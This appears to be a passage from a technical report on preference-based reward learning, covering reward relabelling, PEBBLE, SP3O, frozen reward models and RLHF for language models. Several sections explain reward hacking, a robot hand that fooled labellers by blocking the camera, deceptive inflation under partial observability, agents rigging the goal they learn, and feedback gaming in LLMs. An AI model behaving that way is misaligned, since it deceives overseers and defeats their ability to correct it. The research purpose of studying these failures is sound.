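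Normalisation also protects the value function from arbitrary changes in the reward's scale. If a retrained reward model doubled all its outputs, every value estimate would be half what it should be, even though the model ranked all behaviour as before. Ibarz and colleagues tried to make their agent less sensitive to scale by having it learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, but they couldn't get training to stabilise.

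### How a stale reward corrupts a value target

An off-policy method has to deal with old rewards directly. Each entry in the replay buffer is a transition: an observation, the action taken, and the next observation, usually with the reward as well. To learn the value of the action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma V(o')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $o'$ is the next observation and $V(o')$ is the estimated return from there.

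Suppose a robot once lunged forward, and the reward model at the time gave the lunge +1. Labellers then marked down several clips of lunging, and the updated model gives the lunge −0.5. Let $V(o')$ be 10 and $\gamma$ be 0.99, and suppose a steady step from the same position has a value of 10.

- With the stored reward, the target for the lunge is $1 + 9.9 = 10.9$, so the agent learns to prefer lunging.
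- With the current reward, the target is $-0.5 + 9.9 = 9.4$, so it learns to prefer the steady step.

The labellers have corrected the reward model, but the agent keeps learning from the old, mistaken reward as long as it stays in the buffer. The error also spreads to the positions that lead to this one, because their targets depend on its value. If every stored reward were too high by 1.5, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the value estimates could be too high by $1.5/(1-0.99) = 150$.

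### Keeping old experience and recomputing its rewards

The remedy is relabelling, or recomputing the rewards of stored experience with the current reward model. Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents with DQN, an off-policy method that learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. Their buffer stored a million of the agent's own transitions without rewards. The reward model computed the rewards for each batch when the program drew it for training.

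In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method suited to robots. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recomputes every reward stored in the buffer in a single pass.

Both approaches give the agent up-to-date rewards, so the choice depends mainly on computation. The 2018 agent drew 32 transitions every four steps, or 800,000 in the 100,000 steps between reward-model updates. Relabelling the whole buffer would have taken a similar amount of computation, with a million predictions per update plus 100,000 for the new steps. Relabelling takes less computation than computing rewards as needed if the reward model changes rarely, and more if it changes often.

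Without either remedy, the problem would have been serious, because each transition stayed in the 2018 buffer for a million steps, and the reward model changed ten times in that period.

Relabelling corrects $r$ in the target but not $V(o')$, which the algorithm still has to relearn. In the 2018 system, the sampling priority of each transition could also become outdated. The program drew a transition more often if the value estimate had been further off when it last used that transition. If a reward update later made a transition important, the program could still take a long time to draw it again.

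### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 algorithm updated to use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy method. They tested both on three simulated robots, Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with ten runs each and a program answering the comparisons.

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On six Meta-world robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC and did better than Preference PPO, which had about as many labels or more.

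Comparing each method with its own true-reward version is fair, because SAC usually learns more than PPO from the same amount of experience. But PEBBLE also explored before the first comparison and selected its comparisons differently, so these results don't show how much relabelling contributed. In a separate test on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling alone improved performance significantly. The test covers only one robot, but the result is what we would expect from how value targets are calculated.

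The researchers also taught some behaviours themselves, using one-second clips and at most an hour of labelling for each:

| Behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| A cart swings a pole around | 50 |
| Hopper does a backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped waves a front leg | 200 |
| Walker walks on both legs | 200 |

The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, although nobody has scored the two flips on a common scale. The Walker result corrects a flaw in the benchmark, where an agent trained on the hand-written reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg.

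### DQN against A3C on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN agents, trained without demonstrations, to the 2017 agents. They call the 2017 method A3C, which is the asynchronous counterpart of A2C.

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
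| Enduro | 1,400 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither method is better overall. DQN did much better in Enduro, and A3C did much better in Beamrider. The 2018 system also had no ensemble and chose its pairs at random, so the differences don't come only from the policy's learning algorithm. Still, the table shows that an off-policy agent can learn from a changing reward about as well as an on-policy one, provided it recomputes the rewards.

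This makes the 2017 choice of on-policy training look cautious rather than necessary. PEBBLE's results favour off-policy training for a robot that learns from a short list of positions and speeds. On Atari, the better choice probably depends on the game.

### What the end of an episode gives away

An agent can also learn about its task from when its episodes end, without any labels. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls. If the reward model gives every step the same positive reward, the agent earns more by lasting longer, so it learns to balance the pole. In MountainCar, the episode ends when an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill. If every step gets the same negative reward, the agent learns to reach the top quickly because it loses less that way.

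The imitation library's documentation notes that solving either task takes only one bit of information, the sign of the reward. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything from its labels.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a small task that isolates the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should stay, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should leave. In both versions, any two fragments of equal length have the same total reward, so comparing them can't reveal which version the agent is in. Yet some runs of the 2017 algorithm performed perfectly, while others did no better than random. The reward model had kept its random starting values, which happened to have the right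 sign in some runs.

An algorithm biased towards positive or negative rewards will learn rewards of the same sign every time. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. Two always prolonged the episode and the third always ended it, so each looked expert on one version of the task and failed on the other. Someone who tested only one version could easily mistake this bias for a difference in quality between the implementations. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), warns that episodes of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations.

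Experimenters remove the leak by making every episode the same length:

- On the robots, Christiano and colleagues replaced the early ending with a penalty in the true reward for being outside the normal range of positions. The agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons.
- On Atari, the game still restarted after the agent lost, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended. In every game except Pong, the synthetic labeller counted a penalty at that point.
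- The imitation library stops with an error if it finds episodes of different lengths, unless the user switches off the check. A related project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent as much as the end of an episode would have. It was too small in Seaquest, where the 2018 agents never learned to surface for air. An agent could more than make up for the penalty by shooting more enemies in the time that surfacing would have taken.

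The leak is mainly a problem for measurement. Someone who only wants a working robot may welcome the extra information, and ending hopeless episodes early also speeds up training. The library's documentation accepts early endings when the ending rule is trivial and the task is complex, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. It says researchers should still disclose the rule prominently.

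### Random actions in the rollouts shown to labellers

Changing the learning algorithm doesn't help if the labeller never sees the behaviour that would correct the reward model. Freire and colleagues describe how this can happen partway through training. The policy reaches a very good situation that no comparison has covered. The reward model's prediction for it is more or less arbitrary, so it is probably lower than the predictions for the fairly good situations the policy already reaches regularly. The policy learns to avoid the new situation, which then never appears in a fragment.

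They tried three changes to an implementation of the 2017 algorithm, with 15 runs per task:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly, so that it stays random for longer | Modest gain on a task that is hard to explore |
| Take a random action 10% of the time in rollouts for comparison | As good as or much better than the original on every task |
| Reward the agent for behaviour that is rare in the comparisons | Large gains on some tasks, poor results on two with many possible states |

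The hard exploration task requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives no reward for anything less. A random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. The runs lasted 500,000 steps, or 50,000 episodes, so a policy that stayed random would have reached the goal about 49 times. The reward model's predictions don't change much until it has been trained on several successes, and a policy that stops exploring early may not produce enough of them.

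If actions are random 10% of the time, a 25-step fragment contains 2.5 random actions on average, and only about 7% of fragments contain none. These actions affect what the labeller sees, but the policy trains on its own behaviour as usual.

In the imitation library, the user sets the share of steps that come from partly random rollouts. The default is zero, so anyone who wants them has to turn them on. In these rollouts, a wrapper alternates between the trained policy and random actions:

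1. Choose one of the two at random to start with.
2. After each action, keep the current one with probability 0.5.
3. Otherwise, choose again, with equal chances for each.

The chance of changing to or from random actions after any step is therefore 0.25, so a stretch of random actions lasts four steps on average. About half of all actions in these rollouts are random. To match the 10% in the *DERAIL* experiment, the user would set the share of exploratory steps to about 0.2, but the random actions would then be concentrated in a fifth of the steps.

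Longer random stretches take the agent further from its usual behaviour. Lowering the switching probability from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average stretch to 20 steps. The *DERAIL* tasks were small and a program answered the comparisons, so it isn't clear how well random stretches work when people compare the clips, since people may find jerky clips harder to judge.

### Updating the policy without a reward model

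A more radical way to avoid stale rewards is to have no reward model. Assmus and colleagues do this in SP3O, which updates the policy directly from comparisons of fragments. It has no value function either. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and keep a copy of it, called the reference policy.
2. Cut the trajectories into fragments of $L$ steps and pair them up at random.
3. Collect several answers for each pair, and let $\hat p$ be the share that favour the first fragment.
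4. Convert this share into an estimated difference in return, $D = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$.
5. Adjust the policy several times on these pairs, then discard them and start again.

If 40 of 50 answers favour the first fragment, $D = \ln 4 = 1.39$. If the answers split evenly, $D$ is 0 and the pair has no effect. A unanimous vote would make $D$ infinite, so the estimate needs a cap.

Leaving out a safeguard against large steps, the update in step 5 increases the average over all pairs of

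$$D \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k^1 \mid s_k^1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k^1 \mid s_k^1)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a_k^2 \mid s_k^2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k^2 \mid s_k^2)}$$

Here $s_k^1$ and $a_k^1$ are the state and action at step $k$ of the first fragment, and $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is the policy just before the adjustment. The new policy becomes more likely to repeat the first fragment's actions if $D$ is positive and less likely if $D$ is negative. The program then uses each pair again with the fragments swapped and $-D$ in place of $D$, so it also adjusts the policy on the second fragment. The safeguard, borrowed from PPO, limits how much the objective can improve by moving each action's probability far from its value under the reference policy.

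Assmus and colleagues prove that fragments push the policy in the same direction as whole trajectories would, provided that labellers also take into account how well the current policy would do after each fragment and forecast this accurately. If the forecast may be wrong by up to $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

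where $N$ is the number of steps the labeller watches. Longer fragments mean fewer fragments for the same viewing time, which increases the first term. They also push the uncertain forecast further into the future, which reduces the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 to 50 steps makes the first term 3.2 times as large and the second 36% smaller. In an experiment on the HalfCheetah robot with six viewing budgets, the best fragment length did grow with the budget.

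The researchers compared SP3O with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which also have no reward model. All three compare whole trajectories. The labeller watched the same number of steps for SP3O as for Online DPO and P3O. Each result is an average over 100 runs. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes got longer.

| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
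| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots for at least one of the three fragment lengths tried. This is good evidence for comparing fragments instead of whole trajectories when episodes are long. The experiment doesn't test whether dropping the reward model helps, because none of the methods had one. A comparison with PEBBLE, which does have a reward model, would have been more informative.

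Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-J, to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as fragments. A program scored the toxicity. SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the researchers doubled and quadrupled the length of the generated text, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while Online DPO and P3O reduced it more slowly.

SP3O's main drawback is the number of labels it needs. A reward model trained on old comparisons can score new behaviour, but SP3O discards its comparisons after each iteration and needs new ones for as long as training continues. The robot experiments simulated 50 answers per pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step fragments, each of the 100 iterations used 900 pairs, for a total of 4.5 million answers. At four seconds each, these would take 5,000 hours, while PEBBLE matched training on the true reward with 1,400 comparisons.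 Repeated answers aren't essential, since the language-model experiment used one verdict per pair and set $D$ to +1 or −1, but SP3O still needs new pairs at every iteration.

The simulated labellers also had an advantage over people, who would have to guess how the policy would do after a fragment ended. The program gave the simulated labellers the actual rewards from the rest of the rollout.

Assmus and colleagues therefore recommend SP3O only where feedback is easy to get, for example from a rule or another AI system. They also suggest training a model to predict the labeller's preferences, but acknowledge that this could bring back the problems of a reward model.

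## What happens when the comparisons stop

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its comparisons. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and some of its predictions are too high and others too low. The policy moves towards whatever the model rates highly, so it favours behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose a thousand unfamiliar movements all have a true reward of 0, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is close to 0, but the policy learns to make the movement with the highest prediction, which is about 3.2.

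When the reward model overrates a movement, the policy learns to repeat it. While the comparisons continue, clips of the movement reach the labeller, who prefers other clips, and the next reward-model update lowers the movement's predicted reward. If the comparisons stop, nothing lowers the prediction and training keeps reinforcing the movement.

### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As in their other ablations, a program supplied the labels. Each Atari game had about 5,000 labels and three runs.

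This version did poorly. In some runs of Pong, for example, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the policy's behaviour had moved away from the behaviour in the comparisons.

A random Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably differed mainly in whether the agent had just missed the ball. The reward model could learn from them that missing is bad, but they contained few examples of winning a point. Such a reward model would rate an endless rally as highly as a win. With online feedback, the labeller would eventually have seen the agent win a rally and preferred that clip to one in which neither side scored.

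The experiment changed two things at once, since the labels stopped early and never covered competent play. A fixed set of comparisons that included competent play might have worked better.

### Frozen reward models on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models that had seen good play. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full schedule of 6,800 synthetic labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

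The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside a changing reward model, despite the apparent advantage of having a fully trained reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

The researchers attribute this to loopholes in the learned reward, some of which come from imprecise timing. For example, if a reward model gives its reward just before the agent picks up an item, the agent could repeatedly approach the item and back away. During online training, the labeller can mark down such behaviour as soon as it becomes a significant part of what the agent does. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

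The same reward models had already been used to train successful agents, but they may still have had loopholes that those agents never found. A new agent starts from different random weights and can reach behaviour that the earlier ones never tried.

Freezing did far less damage in the other six games, so a finished reward model can sometimes be used. All three failures were in games that are hard to explore, where the original agents had depended on demonstrations.

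### A good policy without a reusable reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for the causes of these failures. In their experiment on the HalfCheetah robot, longer training between batches of labels improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training a new one. The original policy trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, always with 2,000 synthetic comparisons in 50 batches. For each training length, the researchers produced ten reward models and trained five fresh policies on each, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky run. The reward models probably got worse because the longer-trained policies produced few clips of poor running, which is how a fresh policy runs at first.

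A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a narrow gap in the wall. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The original policies trained with single reward models did well. Some fresh policies did much better, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original policies had mostly stayed in the inner half, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer half, and some reward models assigned squares there a higher reward than any inside.

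Averaging five reward models removed the failures. Every fresh policy did at least as well as the original, because when one model's reward was accidentally high, the others' rarely were. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so testing only those policies would have missed this benefit.

In a simpler grid with a single goal in one corner, the fresh policies did slightly better than the originals. Training the original policy for longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a measure that ignores differences in scale. The fresh policies did no worse as a result. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that the Atari failures may have other causes.

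The loop can produce a good policy and a reward function for training other agents, and the experiments separate the two. To train a good policy, the reward model only has to steer the current policy towards something better at each stage. It can be wrong about clumsy behaviour the policy no longer shows, or about states the policy never reaches. A reward function for training other agents has to be right about those too. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that yields only the policy can't accurately be described as learning a reward function.

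Someone who needs only the trained agent can discard the reward model. Before reusing the reward model, perhaps with a larger network or a different learning algorithm, they should train a fresh policy on it and check the behaviour. It is safer still to keep collecting comparisons while the new policy trains.

### Accurate predictions, failing policies

Accuracy on unseen comparisons can't replace that check. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of noise added, so they included both good and bad behaviour. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

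| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: touch a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring a spoon to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models gave the failing policies higher returns than the successful ones, so the failing policies had learned behavior that the reward models scored highly. In Reacher, the learned return was 45.0 for an arm that folded up and spun, and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

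The feeding task shows how a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still reward the wrong behaviour. Nearly every trajectory in the data approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant a better trajectory. The reward model learned to reward a low signed distance instead of a distance close to zero. Once the spoon passed the mouth, the signed distance became negative and the predicted reward kept rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

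In Reacher, removing irrelevant inputs such as the joint speeds greatly improved the policy. But across the experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted the policy's performance poorly, and some models with over 99% accuracy failed.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general point in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024): low training error does not guarantee low regret for the policy trained on the model. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an action makes up a fraction $p$ of the training data, and the reward model is wrong about it by $e$. This adds $pe$ to the average error. If the average error is $\varepsilon$, all we know about this action is that

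$$e \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If the reward model's average error is 0.01, it can be wrong by at most 0.1 about an action that makes up a tenth of the data, but by as much as 100 about one that makes up a ten-thousandth. A policy that finds the rare action can choose it every time. A low average error is therefore reassuring only if everything the policy might do appears often enough in the data.

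*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the problem can persist even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's behaviour. The argument assumes that the reward network can't represent the labeller's judgement exactly, so the best fit matches that judgement more closely on common behaviour than on rare behaviour. When the policy changes, different behaviour becomes common and the old fit is no longer the best one.

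*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of theory from linear reward models to neural networks. It evaluates a reward model by the value of the resulting policy, and the bounds depend on the shape of the reward near its maximum, where the policy ends up.

### Old comparisons in place of new ones

Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to correct the reward model without new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt $s$, the weight is

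$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(a_l \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy that generated the comparisons. If the current policy is twice as likely to give each response, the pair counts four times as much.

They tested this on small language models that write summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% with the new method, which fitted three reward models in succession.

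It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the weights. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and the method also moves that reference forward each time the reward model changes. In a separate single-run test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the reference alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild, because the raw weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

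Reweighting also can't supply a judgement that nobody has made. If no old comparison shows a spoon behind someone's head, no choice of weights will teach the reward model that this is bad.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons instead. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. A large reward model again supplied the labels in place of people, and most settings had eight runs.

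The gap between the predicted and true scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. This is evidence against dropping old labels, as in the 2017 Atari runs, although the two settings are very different.

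Correcting the reward model didn't always fix the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting the policy from its original state in every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, which had left the policy too predictable to explore.

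Most of the game and robot experiments in this report kept the same policy throughout, apparently without this problem. One difference is that their labels arrived far more often, throughout training rather than in four widely spaced rounds, so mistakes had less time to become entrenched in the policy.

### What fresh comparisons don't correct

Even online feedback arrives with a delay. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score fall for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. The long gaps between labelling sessions gave the agent time to exploit an error in the reward model before a human could rate the resulting behaviour poorly.

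A declining label rate makes rare exploits harder to catch late in training. In the 2018 schedule, the first round had about 52 comparisons, or 104 clips. If an exploit appeared in 1% of clips, the labeller had a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. The last round had about five comparisons, or ten clips, so an exploit had to appear in 10% of clips for the labeller to have the same chance of seeing it. Persistent exploits are easier to catch because the policy repeats them increasingly often.

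More comparisons also don't help if the labeller and the experimenter have different goals. The people labelling the Pong agent's behaviour rewarded it for hitting the ball throughout training, so online feedback kept it on the wrong task. Judged by the game's score, this looks like reward hacking, but the agent was doing what the labellers preferred.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves how badly this can go when labellers give a situation credit for what it may lead to. Its example has three states, which work as follows with one choice of numbers:

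1. In the first state the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds 10% of the time.
2. In the second state it loses 1 point per step, and it can stay or move on.
3. In the third state it earns 13 points and then returns to the first.

Going round this loop earns 1 point per step on average. But the learned reward matches each state's long-term prospects, which are 0, 10 and 12 for the three states. Under this reward, going round earns about 1.8 per step and staying in the second state earns 10. The agent therefore stays there forever, one step from the prize, and loses a point of true reward every step. The theorem assumes a reward that fits the preferences as well as possible, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't prevent this. The "reward pits" in Montezuma's Revenge look like a practical case of the same mistake.

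Labellers can also misjudge what they see, even when they have the right goal. The robot hand that OpenAI described only appeared to grasp the object, because it had moved between the object and the camera. If labellers prefer those clips, each new comparison raises the predicted reward for the trick. Training reinforces whatever the labellers prefer, so this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. The remedy was therefore to change what the labellers saw rather than collect more labels.

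*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses labellers who see only part of what happens. If the policy that looks best to them isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy must differ from the truly best one in at least one of two ways:

- Deceptive inflation: it looks better by making labellers overestimate its behaviour more. The robot hand is an example.
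- Overjustification: it gives up some true reward so that labellers underestimate it less. A robot that kept stopping to hold its work up to the camera would be an example.

This result applies to policies that are optimal for what labellers can see, so better training on the same camera view brings the agent closer to the problem. An ensemble penalty also does little about errors that all its members share.

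### Agents that influence what they learn

In all these cases the agent pursues its current reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that instead maximises whichever reward function it will have learned by the end. Such an agent may try to learn a goal that is easy to achieve.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent says banker, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent says doctor.

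| What the parents would say | What the child can influence | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Nothing, because asking either reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | Which answer it gets, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Its goal, by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |

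In general, let $h$ be everything the agent has done and seen, $\mu$ the environment it is in, and $R$ a possible reward function. Learning is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's experience only provides evidence about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows:

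$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

This must hold from every point in the agent's history, not just from the start.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Asking the father would have been better under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice after some relabelling of its reward functions.

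Unriggability rules out these sacrifices but not all manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

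The researchers tested the career example on a small grid, where a robot had to walk to a parent to ask about its career and then to the money or the stethoscope. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct and trained two agents. The standard agent learned its goal from whichever parent it asked first, or remained split between the goals if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent took its goal from what the mother would say if asked.

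| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walk to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asked, half the weight in its goal stayed on "banker". It avoided asking so that it could still count half of the banker's 10 points.

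One general remedy is to define an agent's goal by what would have happened under a default policy. A counterfactual agent, for example, could pursue the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. Putting its own message in the envelope doesn't change what that person would have written. But someone has to define the default, and terms such as "asking", rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

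This includes the comparison loop, whose main safeguard is that people can correct the reward during training. But the 2017 policy trained on the reward model's current predictions, and its updates gave an action no credit for making a later reward model predict higher rewards. The pathologies on the grid occur only if an agent plans or trains across changes in its reward, which the game and robot agents didn't do.

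An agent can exploit labellers' mistakes without such foresight. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls this feedback gaming, and reserves "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to people's preferences or values. The robot hand was gaming feedback, because the labellers still wanted a real grasp and only misjudged what they saw.

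## The loop in language-model training

Two years after the first Atari experiments, OpenAI researchers applied the loop to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Here the policy is the language model, its observation is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word.

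| Part of the loop | Games and robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | One or two seconds from anywhere in a trajectory | A whole response to a prompt |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained model, often fine-tuned on examples of the task |
| Starting reward model | Random weights | A language model's weights with a new final layer |
| Predicted reward | At every step | Once, for the whole response |
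| Guard against a narrow policy | Entropy bonus | Penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Labelling | Throughout training | In large batches, or only once |

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the two fragments again share a starting state, as they did for Wilson and colleagues in 2012. Labellers no longer have to allow for one agent's better starting position. Scoring the whole response also removes the offset problem, because a constant added to the reward model's output raises every response's score equally, whatever its length. But the reward doesn't show which sentence made a response better.

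Language-model training no longer begins with random rollouts, because random tokens are gibberish, while a pretrained model's first responses are already worth comparing. The reward model also needs less initial training, because it starts from the language model's weights, which already carry a lot of information about text. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs for a single pass over the labels, compared with 200 passes over the first Atari labels. The usual method also no longer includes an ensemble, probably because training several large reward models takes so much computation.

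### A penalty for drifting

An Atari agent starts out random, so nothing about its behaviour is worth preserving. A language model starts with fluent text, and training can ruin it if the reward model gives high scores to nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

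Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response, the penalty is $0.1 \ln 1000 = 0.69$, which is large for rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge and keeps the responses varied.

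Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured what happens when the policy drifts further. They trained several policies against one fixed reward model, each with a different penalty strength, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The penalty can limit this damage without new labels, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

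### Labels during training or before it

Ziegler and colleagues compared online feedback with labels collected only on the starting model's output. In the online runs, the number of labels required before training episode $n$ was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/n_{\text{max}})^2\right)$$

where $N_0$ is the size of the first batch, $N$ is the total number of labels and $n_{\text{max}}$ is the number of episodes, 2 million. The labelling rate falls in a straight line to zero, so half of the later labels arrive in the first 29% of training. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, which solved the 2017 problem of a policy that kept training while the labeller was away. The program retrained the reward model 19 times, always starting again from the language model and using every label collected so far.

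Labellers chose the best of four responses instead of two, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The researchers then had other responses from the finished models compared:

| Task | Labels for each model | How often people preferred the online model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
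| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table. With either figure, online labels seem to have helped with summaries and made no real difference to style. The style tasks needed very little data, perhaps because a pretrained model can already distinguish happy text from sad text. The summary results are noisy, though. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 online labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests large differences between training runs.

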